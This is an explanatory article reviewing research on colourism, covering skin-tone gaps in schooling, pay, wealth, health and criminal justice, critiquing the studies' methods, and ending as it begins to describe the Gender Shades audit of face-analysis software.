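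The median household income of the darkest-skinned respondents was 72 per cent of that of the lightest-skinned. With schooling, employment, marriage, age, sex and location held constant, the difference across the skin-tone scale was about 15 per cent. Holding schooling constant may hide part of the difference, because any effect of skin tone on schooling would also lower later income.

Skin tone did not significantly predict whether people had a job, and darker-skinned people were if anything slightly more likely to have one. Among men with jobs, each step darker in skin tone was associated with 12 per cent lower odds of having a higher-status job, but there was no such link among women. By contrast, the sociologists Verna Keith and Cedric Herring had found, in a survey from 1979–80, that skin tone predicted occupational status only for women.

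Women with darker skin tended to have husbands with less schooling, by about 0.2 years for each step darker, even after adjusting for the women's own schooling and jobs. Men's skin tone was unrelated to their wives' schooling, and skin tone did not predict whether people were married. Spouses also tended to have similar skin tones, which helps families pass on colour and economic advantage together. The same survey found no significant skin-tone gradients among Black immigrants of Caribbean descent.

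The link between skin tone and schooling also appears when researchers measure skin tone directly instead of relying on interviewers' impressions. Branigan, Freese and colleagues (2013), in *Skin color, sex, and educational attainment in the post-civil rights era*, measured the percentage of light that people's skin reflected. Lighter skin went with more schooling among US-born Black men and women and among white women, but not among white men. *Colorism Revisited*, an analysis of two surveys that followed young Americans into adulthood, also reports worse educational and economic outcomes for darker-skinned people within the white, Black and Hispanic groups, but with much weaker evidence that skin colour causes them today.

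Outcomes already differ by skin tone at school. Add Health, one of those two surveys, summarises research in which the darkest-skinned African American girls were three times as likely to be suspended as the lightest-skinned. *Colorism and School-to-Work and School-to-College Transitions of African American Adolescents* reports that the lightest-skinned young men were more likely than darker-skinned ones to find a job and to be in college. Family background, marital status, earlier achievement and the average economic status of the school's pupils were stronger predictors than skin tone.

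### Pay

Evidence on Black Americans' wages is less consistent than evidence on their schooling. Monk cites work by the economist Arthur Goldsmith and colleagues, who found that Black workers with medium skin earned 26.5 per cent less than white workers and those with dark skin 34.5 per cent less, while the difference for light-skinned Black workers was small and not statistically significant. In *Skin-Tone Effects among African Americans*, the economist Joni Hersch compared three data sources and found that lighter skin consistently went with more schooling but less consistently with higher wages.

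In *Colorism and immigrant earnings in the United States, 2015–2024*, Hersch (2024) analysed the hourly wages of 206,961 employed immigrants aged 18 to 70 in the Current Population Survey, the main US government survey of employment. That survey does not record skin colour, so Hersch took ratings from the 2003 New Immigrant Survey, whose interviewers had placed 4,652 people on the Massey–Martin scale, and averaged them by country of birth and gender. For example, every man born in Nigeria received a rating of 8.32, and every man born in Poland 1.96.

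The equations use the natural logarithm of pay, so b is a proportional change and has to be compounded over several steps. The percentage difference over five steps is 100 × (e^(5b) − 1). Hersch's estimates give these results:

| Held constant | b per step | Pay five steps darker |
|---|---|---|
| Age, schooling, gender and survey year | −0.0336 | 15.5% lower |
| Also time in the US, citizenship and location | −0.0294 | 13.7% lower |
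| Also occupation, union cover, full-time work and other features of the job | −0.0167 | 8.0% lower |
| As in the second row, plus race and ethnicity | −0.0057 | 2.8% lower |

Controlling for job characteristics halves the estimate, because immigrants from countries with darker average skin tend to work in lower-paying kinds of job. The reason they do is unclear. If employers steer darker-skinned applicants into those jobs, holding occupation constant removes part of the discrimination from the estimate. But the adjustment removes a difference unrelated to colour if the applicants have qualifications that American employers do not recognise.

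More seriously, the averages cannot separate the effect of skin colour from that of country of birth. Because everyone of the same gender from one country has the same value, Hersch could not compare a lighter-skinned Nigerian man with a darker-skinned one, or hold country of birth constant. Countries with darker average skin may also differ in the quality of their schools, the English their emigrants speak and the visas they arrive on, and Hersch did not control for any of these. Hersch points out that random errors in the colour values would only make the penalty look smaller, but differences between countries are not random and could bias the estimate in either direction.

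The large sample also makes the results look more precise than they are, because skin colour takes few distinct values in the data. When Hersch allowed for this in the second model, the standard error rose elevenfold, from 0.0011 to 0.0121. The estimate remained statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the plausible range for a five-step difference in colour widened to between about 3 and 23 per cent lower pay. Hersch does not report the same correction for the model with race and ethnicity. If its standard error rose by a similar factor, the remaining penalty of 0.0057 would not be statistically distinguishable from zero.

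Hersch's earlier work on the 2003 survey used individual ratings, so it is stronger evidence about colour itself. Immigrants with the lightest skin earned on average 17 per cent more than otherwise comparable immigrants with the darkest, and a penalty remained after Hersch controlled for race, ethnicity and country of birth. The newer estimates are similar, which suggests that pay differences between immigrants from countries with lighter- and darker-skinned populations have not faded. These differences were no smaller among immigrants who had lived in the United States for more than 20 years.

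The Society Pages (2016) describes research in which skin shade predicted the wages of Latin American and Caribbean immigrants better than whether they identified as white or Black, but among immigrants from sub-Saharan Africa, being identified as Black predicted wages better than shade did.

### Wealth

Small differences in income can accumulate into large differences in wealth, because people who earn more can save more and earn returns on their savings. Adames (2023), in *The Cumulative Effects of Colorism*, studied this process using the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, whose participants were born in the early 1980s. Adames divided Black Americans by skin tone and compared each group's assets with those of white Americans.

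The wealth gap between Black and white people was generally smallest for lighter-skinned Black people and largest for darker-skinned ones. Darker-skinned Black people began with less wealth and accumulated it more slowly. These differences remained after Adames adjusted for parents' socioeconomic status, childhood background and the characteristics of the interviewers. Light skin therefore reduced the racial disadvantage in wealth but did not remove it. As people aged, the gaps between Black and white people grew faster than the gaps between Black people of different shades, so race became more important relative to shade.

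### Health

In *The Cost of Color*, Monk (2015) used the National Survey of American Life and found that skin tone predicted how much discrimination Black Americans reported, and that those who reported more had worse mental and physical health. The survey included both interviewers' ratings of skin tone and people's ratings of their own, and the two sometimes gave different results.

The clearest result for physical health was for high blood pressure. Each step darker on a five-point scale of self-rated skin tone was associated with 16 per cent higher odds of having been diagnosed, which compounds to about 81 per cent over four steps. The comparison adjusted for age, sex, body mass index, schooling, poverty, employment and other factors. Because participants reported their own diagnoses, people with undiagnosed high blood pressure would count as healthy.

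Results for mental health depended more on who rated the skin. Each step lighter on the self-rating was associated with 11 per cent lower odds of reporting a period of several days of feeling sad, empty or depressed. Interviewers' ratings alone did not predict this. When the model included both ratings, people whom interviewers rated as lighter were more likely to report such a period. Neither rating was related to major depression once other characteristics were held constant.

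Monk proposes that self-ratings partly reflect how others have treated a person over a lifetime, which could explain why they predict health better. But if mistreatment leads people to see themselves as darker, a link between self-ratings and depression does not show that people with darker skin are more often depressed, because the ratings partly measure mistreatment.

Lighter skin was also not always an advantage. Darker-skinned people reported more skin-colour discrimination from whites, but *The Cost of Color*, a research summary in *Contexts*, notes that both the lightest- and the darkest-skinned people reported more discrimination from other Black people than those in the middle. According to *How skin color matters for the physical and mental health*, Monk (2015) found that medium-skinned African Americans had better mental health than those with the lightest or darkest skin. Light-skinned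 people can also be suspected of not being authentically Black.

In *Light Privilege?*, Hargrove (2019) followed 1,680 African American adults over four rounds of a heart-health study and found that darker skin was associated with worse health among women but not among men.

Barlow, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Experiences of In-Group and Out-Group Skin Tone Discrimination*, tested whether treatment based on skin tone predicts later heart disease or stroke. They used the Jackson Heart Study, which followed African American adults around Jackson, Mississippi, from 2000 to 2016. At the start, 3,519 participants said whether, because of their skin tone, Black people and white people treated them better than, worse than or the same as other Black people. During follow-up, 282 of them had a stroke or developed coronary heart disease.

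Barlow and colleagues reported hazard ratios, which compare how quickly disease develops in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. Compared with people who reported no difference in treatment, those who said other Black people treated them better had a ratio of 1.33 for stroke and coronary heart disease combined (95 per cent confidence interval 0.95 to 1.83). Those who said Black people treated them worse had a ratio of 0.87. For coronary heart disease alone, people who said white people treated them worse had a ratio of 1.43 (interval 0.92 to 2.16).

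All of these intervals include 1, as did every other comparison in the fully adjusted main analysis, so the data are compatible with no association. In a further analysis that updated people's answers over time, better treatment by Black people predicted more disease (ratio 1.44, interval 1.04 to 1.95). Barlow and colleagues suggest that seeing others treated badly may be stressful. But the study compared several kinds of treatment across four disease outcomes, so one result of this size could easily be chance. The analysis also included no measure of participants' skin tone, so it tested the effects of perceived treatment and cannot show whether darker-skinned people developed more heart disease.

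### Arrest and prison

Monk (2018), in *The color of punishment*, again used the National Survey of American Life, this time to study contact with the criminal justice system. The main analysis covered 2,849 US-born Black adults, of whom 33 per cent said they had ever been arrested and 13 per cent that they had been in prison or jail. Black interviewers had rated the respondents' skin tone on a seven-step scale.

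Each step darker in skin tone was associated with 14 per cent higher odds of ever having been arrested and 13 per cent higher odds of ever having been incarcerated. The odds of each roughly doubled over the six steps from lightest to darkest. Monk controlled for age, sex, schooling, employment, poverty, marriage, region, marijuana and cocaine use, trouble with adults in childhood, and neighbourhood crime and drug problems. The gradient was steepest among men, whose predicted probability of incarceration rose from 13 per cent for the lightest-skinned to 28 per cent for the darkest-skinned.

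These controls are unusually detailed, but they do not include how serious the alleged offences were. Some also describe people at the time of the interview, which may have been years after the arrest. A prison sentence can make someone poorer or unemployed, so controlling for income and employment does not cleanly compare people who were alike before police stopped them. Monk accepts that unmeasured differences in behaviour could explain some of the association, and calls the results suggestive of bias but not proof of it.

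Other research gives some support for a link between darker skin and arrest. Karletta White found that among young adults in the Add Health survey, the odds of arrest were 18 per cent higher for each step darker on the skin-tone scale. Monk cites a 2017 study led by Amelia Branigan as an exception, but objects that it used instrument readings from the inner arm, whereas police officers react to faces.

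In a 2011 study, Jill Viglione, Lance Hannon and Robert DeFina compared the sentences of more than 12,000 Black women imprisoned in North Carolina between 1995 and 2009. Correctional officers had assessed the women's skin tone. According to TheGrio's *Do darker skinned black women get harsher sentences?* (2011), light-skinned women received sentences about 12 per cent shorter than those of darker-skinned women and served about 11 per cent less time. The American Prospect reported that the comparison accounted for the type of crime and each woman's criminal history.

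Prison records cover many more people than most surveys and give exact sentence lengths, but they leave out women who avoided prison. If judges give light-skinned women probation more often, the light-skinned women in prison may have committed more serious crimes than the darker-skinned women there, and the true difference in punishment would be larger than 12 per cent. The figures also compare only two groups, so they do not show whether sentences lengthen steadily as skin tone darkens.

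Appearance may also affect who is sentenced to death. The psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt and colleagues found that Black defendants who looked more stereotypically Black, in skin tone and facial features, were more likely to receive a death sentence.

### Comparing colour gaps with the Black–White gap

Monk has argued that inequality by skin colour among Black Americans is often as large as inequality between Black and white Americans. The best-known example is schooling. Among people aged 25 to 44, the lightest-skinned Black Americans had 15.4 months more schooling than the darkest-skinned, while white Americans had 10.2 months more than Black Americans on average.

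The first figure is the difference between the two ends of the skin-tone scale, while the second is the difference between two averages. Few people are at either end of the scale. Interviewers in the National Survey of American Life rated only 2.5 per cent of Black respondents "very light" and 2.7 per cent "very dark", while 72 per cent were medium or one shade either side. If the 15.4 months were spread evenly over the scale's six steps, each step would account for about 2.6 months, and two people within the middle three shades would differ by at most about five months, half the average racial gap. The two figures also come from different surveys, conducted two to four years apart.

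The income gap between Black and white families was larger than the gap between the darkest- and lightest-skinned Black respondents. The darkest-skinned respondents' median household income was 72 per cent of the lightest-skinned respondents', whereas the median Black family's income in 2004 was 62 per cent of the median white family's. Adames found that racial gaps in wealth also grew faster than gaps by skin tone.

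The claim is better supported for arrest. Among Black men, the predicted probability of ever having been arrested rose from 36 per cent for the lightest-skinned to 66 per cent for the darkest-skinned. That difference of 30 percentage points is twice the 15-point difference between Black and white men. Another passage in the paper implies a colour gap of 25 points, which would still be larger than the racial gap. But the comparison again uses the extremes of skin tone and the averages for each race. The white participants were also not typical of white Americans, because the survey recruited them from areas where Black people also lived.

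Incarceration shows why researchers might want to measure both race and skin tone. About 11 per cent of white respondents and 11 per cent of the lightest-skinned Black respondents had been incarcerated, compared with roughly 20 per cent of Black respondents at the darker end of the range. After controlling for social and economic background, Monk found no significant difference between Black and white respondents but did find one by skin tone among Black respondents. A researcher who recorded only race might have concluded that background fully explained the disparity. These results do not prove that the skin-tone gap is larger than the racial gap, because one estimate can be significant and another not even when the difference between them is not significant.

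*Skin Color and the Criminal Justice System* (Burch, 2015) found that Black men sentenced for a first offence in Georgia received sentences 4.25 per cent longer on average than white men's, after accounting for legally relevant factors. That is smaller than the 12 per cent difference by shade among women in North Carolina, but the two studies cover different states, sexes and types of offender, so comparing them does not show whether the gap by race or the gap by shade is larger.

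### The dispute over declining gradients

Some of these gradients may have weakened after the civil rights movement. In *The Significance of Color Declines*, Gullickson (2005) reanalysed the surveys behind three influential studies that had found no decline. Those studies had compared survey years, which can hide changes between generations interviewed in the same year. Gullickson compared people by birth year and found that skin tone differences in schooling and work shrank significantly among those born from the mid-1940s onwards, but differences in the status of their spouses did not. Occupational differences also narrowed during the 1980s.

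Goldsmith and colleagues replied that the later data included too few light-skinned people. Only 15 remained in the sample by the third round of the National Survey of Black Americans, so a handful of unusual careers could make a gradient appear or disappear. This seriously weakens conclusions about the 1980s, but it matters less for comparisons between older and younger people in the first round, before most light-skinned participants had dropped out.

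Monk's results from 2001–2003 more directly challenge Gullickson's finding of a decline. The adjusted schooling gap was a third larger than the one researchers had found in the 1979–80 survey. That comparison combines people of all ages, so on its own it cannot show whether the gap narrowed for later generations. But the 15.4-month gap was among people aged 25 to 44, who were born between about 1957 and 1978, well after Gullickson's decline began. The gap may have shrunk for some of these cohorts, but it had clearly not disappeared.

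*Am I Still Too Black For You?* could reconcile some of the findings. It compares older and younger Black Americans, holding family background constant. It reports that people with dark and very dark skin remained at an educational disadvantage, but younger people with medium skin no longer had less schooling than those with lighter skin.

A study that fits a straight line could miss this change. Suppose light-, medium- and dark-skinned people average 14, 13 and 12 years of schooling in an older generation, and 14, 14 and 12 in a younger one. If the three groups are equal in size, the best-fitting line falls by one year of schooling per step from light to dark in both generations, even though the medium-skinned group has caught up with the light-skinned group.

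## When a skin-colour gap is discrimination

An employer discriminates by skin colour if the same applicant would have fared better with lighter skin. Surveys cannot observe this directly, because each person appears in them with only one skin tone. Researchers who infer discrimination from a skin-colour gradient therefore argue by elimination:

1. Outcomes get worse as skin gets darker.
2. Family background and other differences between lighter- and darker-skinned people do not explain the pattern.
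3. Errors in measuring skin colour do not explain it.
4. Therefore, other people treat those with darker skin worse because of their colour.

Surveys support the first claim for many outcomes, though not for every group. Most of the dispute is about whether researchers have ruled out the other explanations.

The conclusion also covers indirect discrimination, as well as an employer's dislike of dark skin. If a company rewards good looks and local standards of beauty favour light skin, darker-skinned staff will lose out even if no manager thinks about colour.

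### Inherited disadvantage

People with darker skin may be poorer today because employers discriminated against their parents and grandparents, who then had less to pass on. *Colorism Revisited*, by the sociologist Mauricio Bucca, sets this out as a causal model. Parents' skin colour influences their children's skin colour. Where employers discriminated by colour, parents' skin colour also influenced their income and wealth, which affect how well their children do. Children's skin colour will then correlate with their success even if nobody now pays attention to skin colour.

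Suppose employers once paid light-skinned workers $60,000 a year and equally able dark-skinned workers $40,000, but employers today ignore colour. If every extra $10,000 of parents' income raises a child's eventual pay by $4,000, the children of light-skinned parents will earn $8,000 more on average. Past discrimination caused this gap, but a law against discrimination by today's employers would not close it. Bucca suggests reparations and investment in disadvantaged groups as remedies for inherited gaps.

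In this example, comparing children whose parents had the same income would make the gap disappear. But surveys rarely record everything that parents pass on. Two families with the same income can have very different savings. If lighter-skinned families tend to have more savings, the advantage this gives their children will look like an effect of skin colour.

Controlling for parents' income can also hide discrimination, a problem statisticians call collider bias. Suppose a light-skinned and a dark-skinned parent both earned $50,000 at a time when employers favoured light skin. The dark-skinned parent probably needed more ability to reach that income, and may have passed some of that ability on. If employers today ignored colour, the dark-skinned parent's child would tend to earn more than the other child. Equal earnings would therefore be a sign of discrimination, even though there is no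 gap between the children.

The supplement to *Colorism Revisited* describes simulations in which the true effect of skin colour was zero. Leaving out family background generally produced a larger error than the collider bias caused by controlling for it, so Bucca recommends including the control. Controlling for the parents' skin colour would avoid both problems, but Bucca knew of no survey that recorded the skin colour of both parents and children.

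Some confounders have little to do with parents' money. African Americans who stayed in the South during the Great Migration, the twentieth-century movement of Black families to northern cities, had less European ancestry than those who left. If southerners therefore have darker skin on average and also earn less, a national survey will show an income gap by skin colour that partly reflects region. Similarly, an Italian employer who dislikes southern accents would probably hire fewer darker-skinned people, because southern Italians tend to be darker than northerners. That employer would be discriminating by regional origin rather than skin colour.

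### Why controlling for schooling can hide discrimination

Researchers often compare the pay of lighter- and darker-skinned workers with the same schooling. This helps show whether employers pay equally educated people differently, but it is misleading as a measure of all discrimination by colour, because earlier discrimination by teachers may have affected the workers' schooling.

Suppose teachers encourage lighter-skinned pupils more, and as a result those pupils average 14 years of schooling while darker-skinned pupils average 12. Each year of schooling adds $2 to hourly pay, and employers also pay darker-skinned workers $1 an hour less than equally educated lighter-skinned workers. The total pay gap is $5 an hour. Controlling for schooling reduces the measured gap to $1, although discrimination caused the full $5.

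The same problem arises with any control that skin colour may itself have affected. Controlling for job characteristics halved the estimated pay penalty among immigrants, but Hersch acknowledges that skin colour may have affected those characteristics too. Bucca leaves out physical attractiveness for this reason. Parents' schooling is a safer control because parents usually finished it before anyone could react to the child's colour.

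### Comparing siblings

Comparing full siblings removes much of the inherited disadvantage without having to measure it. Researchers usually do this with a sibling fixed-effects model. For two siblings, it amounts to:

difference in outcome = b × difference in shade + effects of differences in age, sex and other characteristics

Only families whose children differ in shade provide information about b. Most siblings in American surveys have similar ratings, so even a large survey may contain few useful families, and those families may be unusual. In Bucca's data, the white and Black siblings who differed in shade tended to have richer and better-educated parents than other respondents of the same race.

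Random rating errors also shrink the estimated skin-tone gradient more in sibling comparisons than in comparisons of unrelated people. Suppose true skin tone has a variance of 1, rating error has a variance of 0.25, and siblings' true skin tones have a correlation of 0.7. Among unrelated people, the estimated gradient will be 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of the true one. Between siblings, the true difference in skin tone has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.6, and the error in that difference has a variance of 0.5. The estimated gradient will therefore be 0.6/1.1, or about 55 per cent, of the true one.

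Parents may also treat their children differently depending on skin colour. Bucca cites research in Brazil by Marcos Rangel, who found that parents favoured their lighter-skinned children. Other parents may spend more on a darker-skinned child to make up for discrimination outside the home. A sibling comparison cannot show how much parents, teachers and employers each contribute to the gap between siblings.

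### High blood pressure in siblings

Laidley and colleagues used siblings in the Add Health survey to test whether darker skin leads to high blood pressure. Interviewers rated participants' skin colour on a five-step scale when the participants were about 18 to 26. About six years later, participants said whether a health professional had ever told them they had high blood pressure.

Among 446 Black and Latino siblings, each step darker in skin colour was associated with an 8.8-percentage-point higher probability of a diagnosis, after adjustment for age, sex, body mass index and time spent outdoors. This difference is large, since only 10.5 per cent of all the siblings in the study reported a diagnosis. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 16 points (standard error 3.8). Among 1,496 siblings of all races, the estimate was 4.3 points and not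 statistically significant.

The difference is unlikely to be due to darker-skinned siblings seeing doctors more often. Laidley and colleagues estimated it at just over 9 points when they also counted people whose blood pressure was high when measured by the survey team. The result also doesn't seem to come from siblings having interviewers of different races, because it was concentrated among those whose interviewers were of the same race.

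Genes are harder to rule out, because siblings can inherit different variants and some might affect both skin colour and blood pressure. Laidley and colleagues tested whether six variants linked to pigmentation predicted high blood pressure in white participants, who they thought were less likely to suffer colour discrimination. Only one did, and it mainly affects eye colour and did not predict skin tone in their data. But other variants could matter, and the six tested could be linked to different neighbouring genes in Black participants.

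The association came mainly from brother-sister pairs rather than same-sex siblings. Laidley and colleagues attribute this to larger differences in skin tone between brothers and sisters. Because the association comes mainly from these pairs, it also depends heavily on how well the model adjusts for differences between men and women.

The study found no direct sign that discrimination was the cause. Participants who said others treated them with less respect were no more likely to have high blood pressure, and adjusting for these answers barely changed the estimate for skin tone. This is weak evidence against discrimination, because only 31 of 546 Black and Latino participants reported disrespect that they attributed to race or colour. The study makes family background a less likely explanation for the gradient in blood pressure, but how skin colour leads to illness remains unclear.

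### College, earnings and household income

In *Colorism Revisited* (2024), Bucca applied two methods to Add Health and the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997 (NLSY97). The main method controlled for parents' income, schooling and use of public assistance, and for whether both biological parents lived at home. It also adjusted for age, gender, region, parents' birthplace and the interviewer's race. The second compared siblings.

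This table gives the main estimates for each step lighter on a five-step scale. The income figures are percentage changes calculated from Bucca's logarithmic estimates.

| Group and survey | College degree (percentage points) | Own earnings | Household income |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Add Health | +10.5 | −2.5% | −4.8% |
| White, NLSY97 | +7.1 | +10.1% | +3.5% |
| Black, Add Health | +1.1 | +4.6% | +8.0% |
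| Black, NLSY97 | +0.7 | −2.0% | +4.0% |
| Hispanic, Add Health | +7.1 | +6.0% | +44.6% |
| Hispanic, NLSY97 | −0.7 | +0.4% | +24.1% |

Only five of the 18 estimates are statistically significant: the college estimates for white people in both surveys and for Hispanic people in Add Health, and the household income estimates for Hispanic people in both surveys. None of the estimates for people's own earnings is significant. Before Bucca controlled for family background, lighter skin significantly predicted earnings among Black and Hispanic people in Add Health and among white people in NLSY97.

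The college results for white people are surprising, but one step on the scale is a very large difference among them. White participants in Add Health had an average rating of 4.96 out of 5, so the estimate depends on the few whom interviewers rated darker than "white". Some of them may have had Middle Eastern or North African ancestry. Federal statistics have traditionally classed people with this ancestry as white, but other Americans often do not see them that way. If so, skin colour may partly stand in for ethnicity.

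Family background does not seem to explain the household income gap among Hispanic people. Controlling for it raised the estimated gap in log income from 0.28 to 0.37 in Add Health and from 0.20 to 0.22 in NLSY97. Hispanic people's own earnings varied little with skin tone, so much of the gap may come from the income of spouses or other people in the household. Bucca notes that household income reflects whom people marry as well as how employers treat them. Differences between Hispanic groups could also contribute, since the listed controls do not include national origin. Cuban Americans, for example, tend to have lighter skin than other Hispanic Americans.

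Bucca also calculated how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain these results. To reduce the college estimates for white people to zero, the confounder would have to account for about a third of the variation that the controls left unexplained in both skin colour and college completion. The figures for Hispanic household income were similar, at 30 and 35 per cent. A confounder accounting for only 8 to 10 per cent would make those income estimates statistically insignificant.

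A confounder as strong as parents' income would not remove the main results, but this is a lenient test because parents' income accounted for less than 1 per cent of the remaining variation in skin colour. Parents' own skin colour would probably account for much more.

Bucca concludes that Black Americans face a general penalty for being Black, with little or no further penalty for darker skin. The college estimates support this fairly well, since both surveys rule out an advantage of more than about 6 percentage points for each step lighter. The income estimates are much less precise. For Black household income in Add Health, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 per cent lower to 28 per cent higher for each step lighter. That easily includes the gradient Monk found, which Bucca gives as 3 per cent per step on a seven-step scale, or about 4.5 per cent per step on a five-step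 scale.

The sibling comparisons were largely inconclusive. The number of people in families whose siblings differed in shade ranged from 26 white participants in Add Health to 202 in NLSY97. Lighter-skinned white siblings were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to have a degree, with a wide margin of error, and the estimated differences for Black and Hispanic siblings were close to zero. Lighter-skinned Black siblings had higher household incomes in both surveys, but neither difference was significant at the 5 per cent level. Lighter-skinned Hispanic siblings had higher estimated incomes in one survey and lower in the other. The only significant result was that lighter-skinned white siblings in Add Health earned less than darker-skinned ones, which could easily be due to chance with so few people.

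### Schooling in Latin America

Bucca used skin ratings that mostly came before the outcomes, to reduce the risk that interviewers had seen successful people as lighter-skinned than they were. Add Health participants were 18 to 26 when interviewers rated them, and 33 to 44 when they reported their income. The timing helps less with college, because NLSY97 interviewers rated people aged 24 to 30, many of whom would already have had their degrees.

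Castillo and Salgado addressed differences between interviewers more directly. They analysed interviews from 2016–17 with 23,163 adults in 18 Latin American countries, in which 724 interviewers rated skin colour on the PERLA palette. The outcome was years of completed schooling, and they controlled for mother's education, racial or ethnic identity, size of town, age, sex and country.

They used a method called double machine learning, which allows the controls to have complicated effects. One model predicts each person's schooling from the controls, and another predicts their skin colour. The researchers then test whether people who are darker than predicted also have less schooling than predicted:

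effect = Σ (colour − predicted colour) × (schooling − predicted schooling) / Σ (colour − predicted colour)²

To avoid fitting the predictions too closely to the people being studied, Castillo and Salgado divided the sample into ten parts and predicted each part with models trained on the other nine.

People whose skin was one standard deviation darker than their country's average had 0.32 fewer years of schooling. When Castillo and Salgado compared only people rated by the same interviewer, the difference rose to 0.45 years. We would expect this rise if some interviewers rate everyone too dark and others rate everyone too light, because pooling their ratings would obscure real differences in skin colour.

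Castillo and Salgado infer that interviewers' subjectivity did not create the gradient. Their result makes fixed differences between interviewers an unlikely cause, but it does not rule out a bias that all interviewers share. If every interviewer sees university graduates as half a shade lighter than they are, comparing people rated by the same interviewer will not remove the bias. This is a real risk because interviewers chose the shade after talking to the person.

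Castillo and Salgado describe their estimates as causal, which depends on three assumptions:

- no unmeasured factor is related to both skin colour and schooling once the controls are in place
- people with the same characteristics on the other controls vary enough in skin colour to compare
- each interviewer uses the palette consistently

The first assumption is the hardest to accept. Mother's education was the only measure of family background, so the estimates may include the effects of inherited wealth or the father's occupation. Castillo and Salgado mention early health, school quality and neighbourhood opportunities as possible confounders. Controlling for racial identity could bias the estimate the other way. If people identify as Black partly because of their skin colour, and teachers treat Black pupils worse, this control removes part of the effect of colour.

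They also define the effect broadly, as the result of living with a given skin colour in a racially unequal society, so it could include parents' expectations and segregated schools as well as teachers' behaviour. The results are good evidence that mothers' education and interviewers' fixed habits do not explain the gradient, but they do not measure discrimination by schools.

The schooling gap also varied between groups of countries. It was 0.61 years per standard deviation in Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Uruguay, where more people identify as white, 0.41 years in Brazil and the Dominican Republic, and 0.32 years in Colombia, Panama and Venezuela. Castillo and Salgado suggest that darker skin is less of a disadvantage where law and politics recognise Black identities, but these countries also differ in many other ways.

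### Changing the skin tone in a photograph

Controls and sibling comparisons cannot guarantee that lighter- and darker-skinned people are alike in every other way. *Those who tan and those who don't* notes that survey researchers find it nearly impossible to rule out unmeasured differences, such as the quality of people's schooling. An experimenter can avoid the problem by giving evaluators the same application with a lighter or darker photograph, so that the applicant's history is identical. Making both versions from one photograph also keeps face shape and hair the same, which no comparison of real people can do.

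Vijaya and Bhullar ran an experiment of this kind in India, where advertisements for skin-lightening products have linked pale skin to success at work. Participants evaluated job candidates from fixed résumés, with photographs altered to vary skin tone. They showed no statistically significant preference for candidates with lighter skin.

This is evidence against a large bias in that setting, but a non-significant result does not rule out a smaller one. In an experiment with 200 evaluations of each version and an approval rate of about 50 per cent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 percentage points. Study participants may also be more careful to be fair than managers making real decisions. Even a precise result would apply only to the first look at an application, and discrimination could still occur at school or in promotion.

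Better-known hiring experiments vary names instead of photographs. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2003), researchers answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names received 50 per cent more calls for interview than those with typically African American names. This is strong evidence of racial discrimination, but the experiment did not test colourism, because employers could not tell a lighter-skinned Black applicant from a darker-skinned one.

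### How analysts' choices change the answer

Researchers can reach different conclusions about skin colour from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. Referees have to judge whether a foul was deliberate or dangerous, so bias could affect their decisions.

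The data covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13, and the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers. Two people who did not know the research question rated the skin tone of the 1,586 players with photographs. Their ratings correlated at 0.92, so disagreement about skin tone was not a major problem.

The teams compared the odds of a red card for players with very dark skin with the odds for players with very light skin. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. If very light-skinned players received red cards in 4 of every 1,000 matches, a ratio of 1.31 would mean about 5.2 for very dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency for darker-skinned players to get more red cards, and the other nine found no significant difference.

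The full range exaggerates the disagreement. Twenty-two of the 29 estimates lay between 1.10 and 1.48, and the highest, 2.93, had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, too wide to be useful. Still, a newspaper could have reported bias or no clear evidence of bias depending on which team it asked. None of the factors examined, which were the analysts' expertise, their earlier beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their methods, readily explained the differences.

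The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. The only controls that more than half of them used were the number of matches and the player's position. Whether to control for position depends on the question. Defenders may commit more serious fouls because of their role, so a test of referees' bias should compare players in the same position. But if coaches push darker-skinned players into defence because of stereotypes, controlling for position hides that earlier discrimination, just as controlling for schooling can hide discrimination by teachers.

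Controls for club and league caused a dispute during the project. The data listed each player's club and league at the time of collection, not necessarily those he played in when he received a red card. One team leader found that these controls might explain why some results were not significant. The organisers then asked the ten teams that had used them to repeat their analyses without them, and let the teams choose which version to keep.

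The data recorded red cards but not the fouls behind them, so no choice of controls could have settled whether referees were biased. If darker-skinned players committed more serious fouls, unbiased referees would also have given them more red cards. Silberzahn and colleagues say the data could show an association but not its cause.

The problem extends beyond football and skin colour. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently tested each of 100 claims, each taken from a different published study. Only 34 per cent of their analyses gave the same result as the original within a set tolerance. Results outside the tolerance do not necessarily contradict the original finding, but they suggest caution about the exact size of any single estimate, including those for skin colour.

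### Colour in US discrimination law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating because of "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Because the Act lists colour separately from race, a worker can complain of colour discrimination by someone of the same race. A worker claiming unequal treatment has to show what a particular employer did and why, so evidence that outcomes vary with skin colour in the general population would not be enough.

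The best-known early case is *Walker v. Secretary of the Treasury*. Tracy Walker, a light-skinned Black woman who worked for the Internal Revenue Service in Atlanta, said her darker-skinned Black supervisor had caused her dismissal because of her complexion. The government argued that one Black person could not bring a colour discrimination claim over the actions of another. In 1989 a federal court in Georgia rejected that argument and allowed the claim to go ahead. The court ruled against Walker on the facts the following year.

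## What the Gender Shades audit tested and found

Software is easier to audit for differences by skin tone than an employer is, because an auditor can give a program hundreds of photographs and count its mistakes without depending on what people remember or choose to report. But the people in the photographs still differ in more than skin tone.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known audit of this kind. It grew out of an art installation that Joy Buolamwini was building as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, visitors were meant to control projected patterns by moving their heads, but the commercial face-tracking program did not work reliably for darker-skinned people, so a lighter-skinned member of the team had to demonstrate the installation. Buolamwini,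 who is Black, then submitted photographs of herself to several commercial programs. Some did not detect a face, and the others got her gender wrong.

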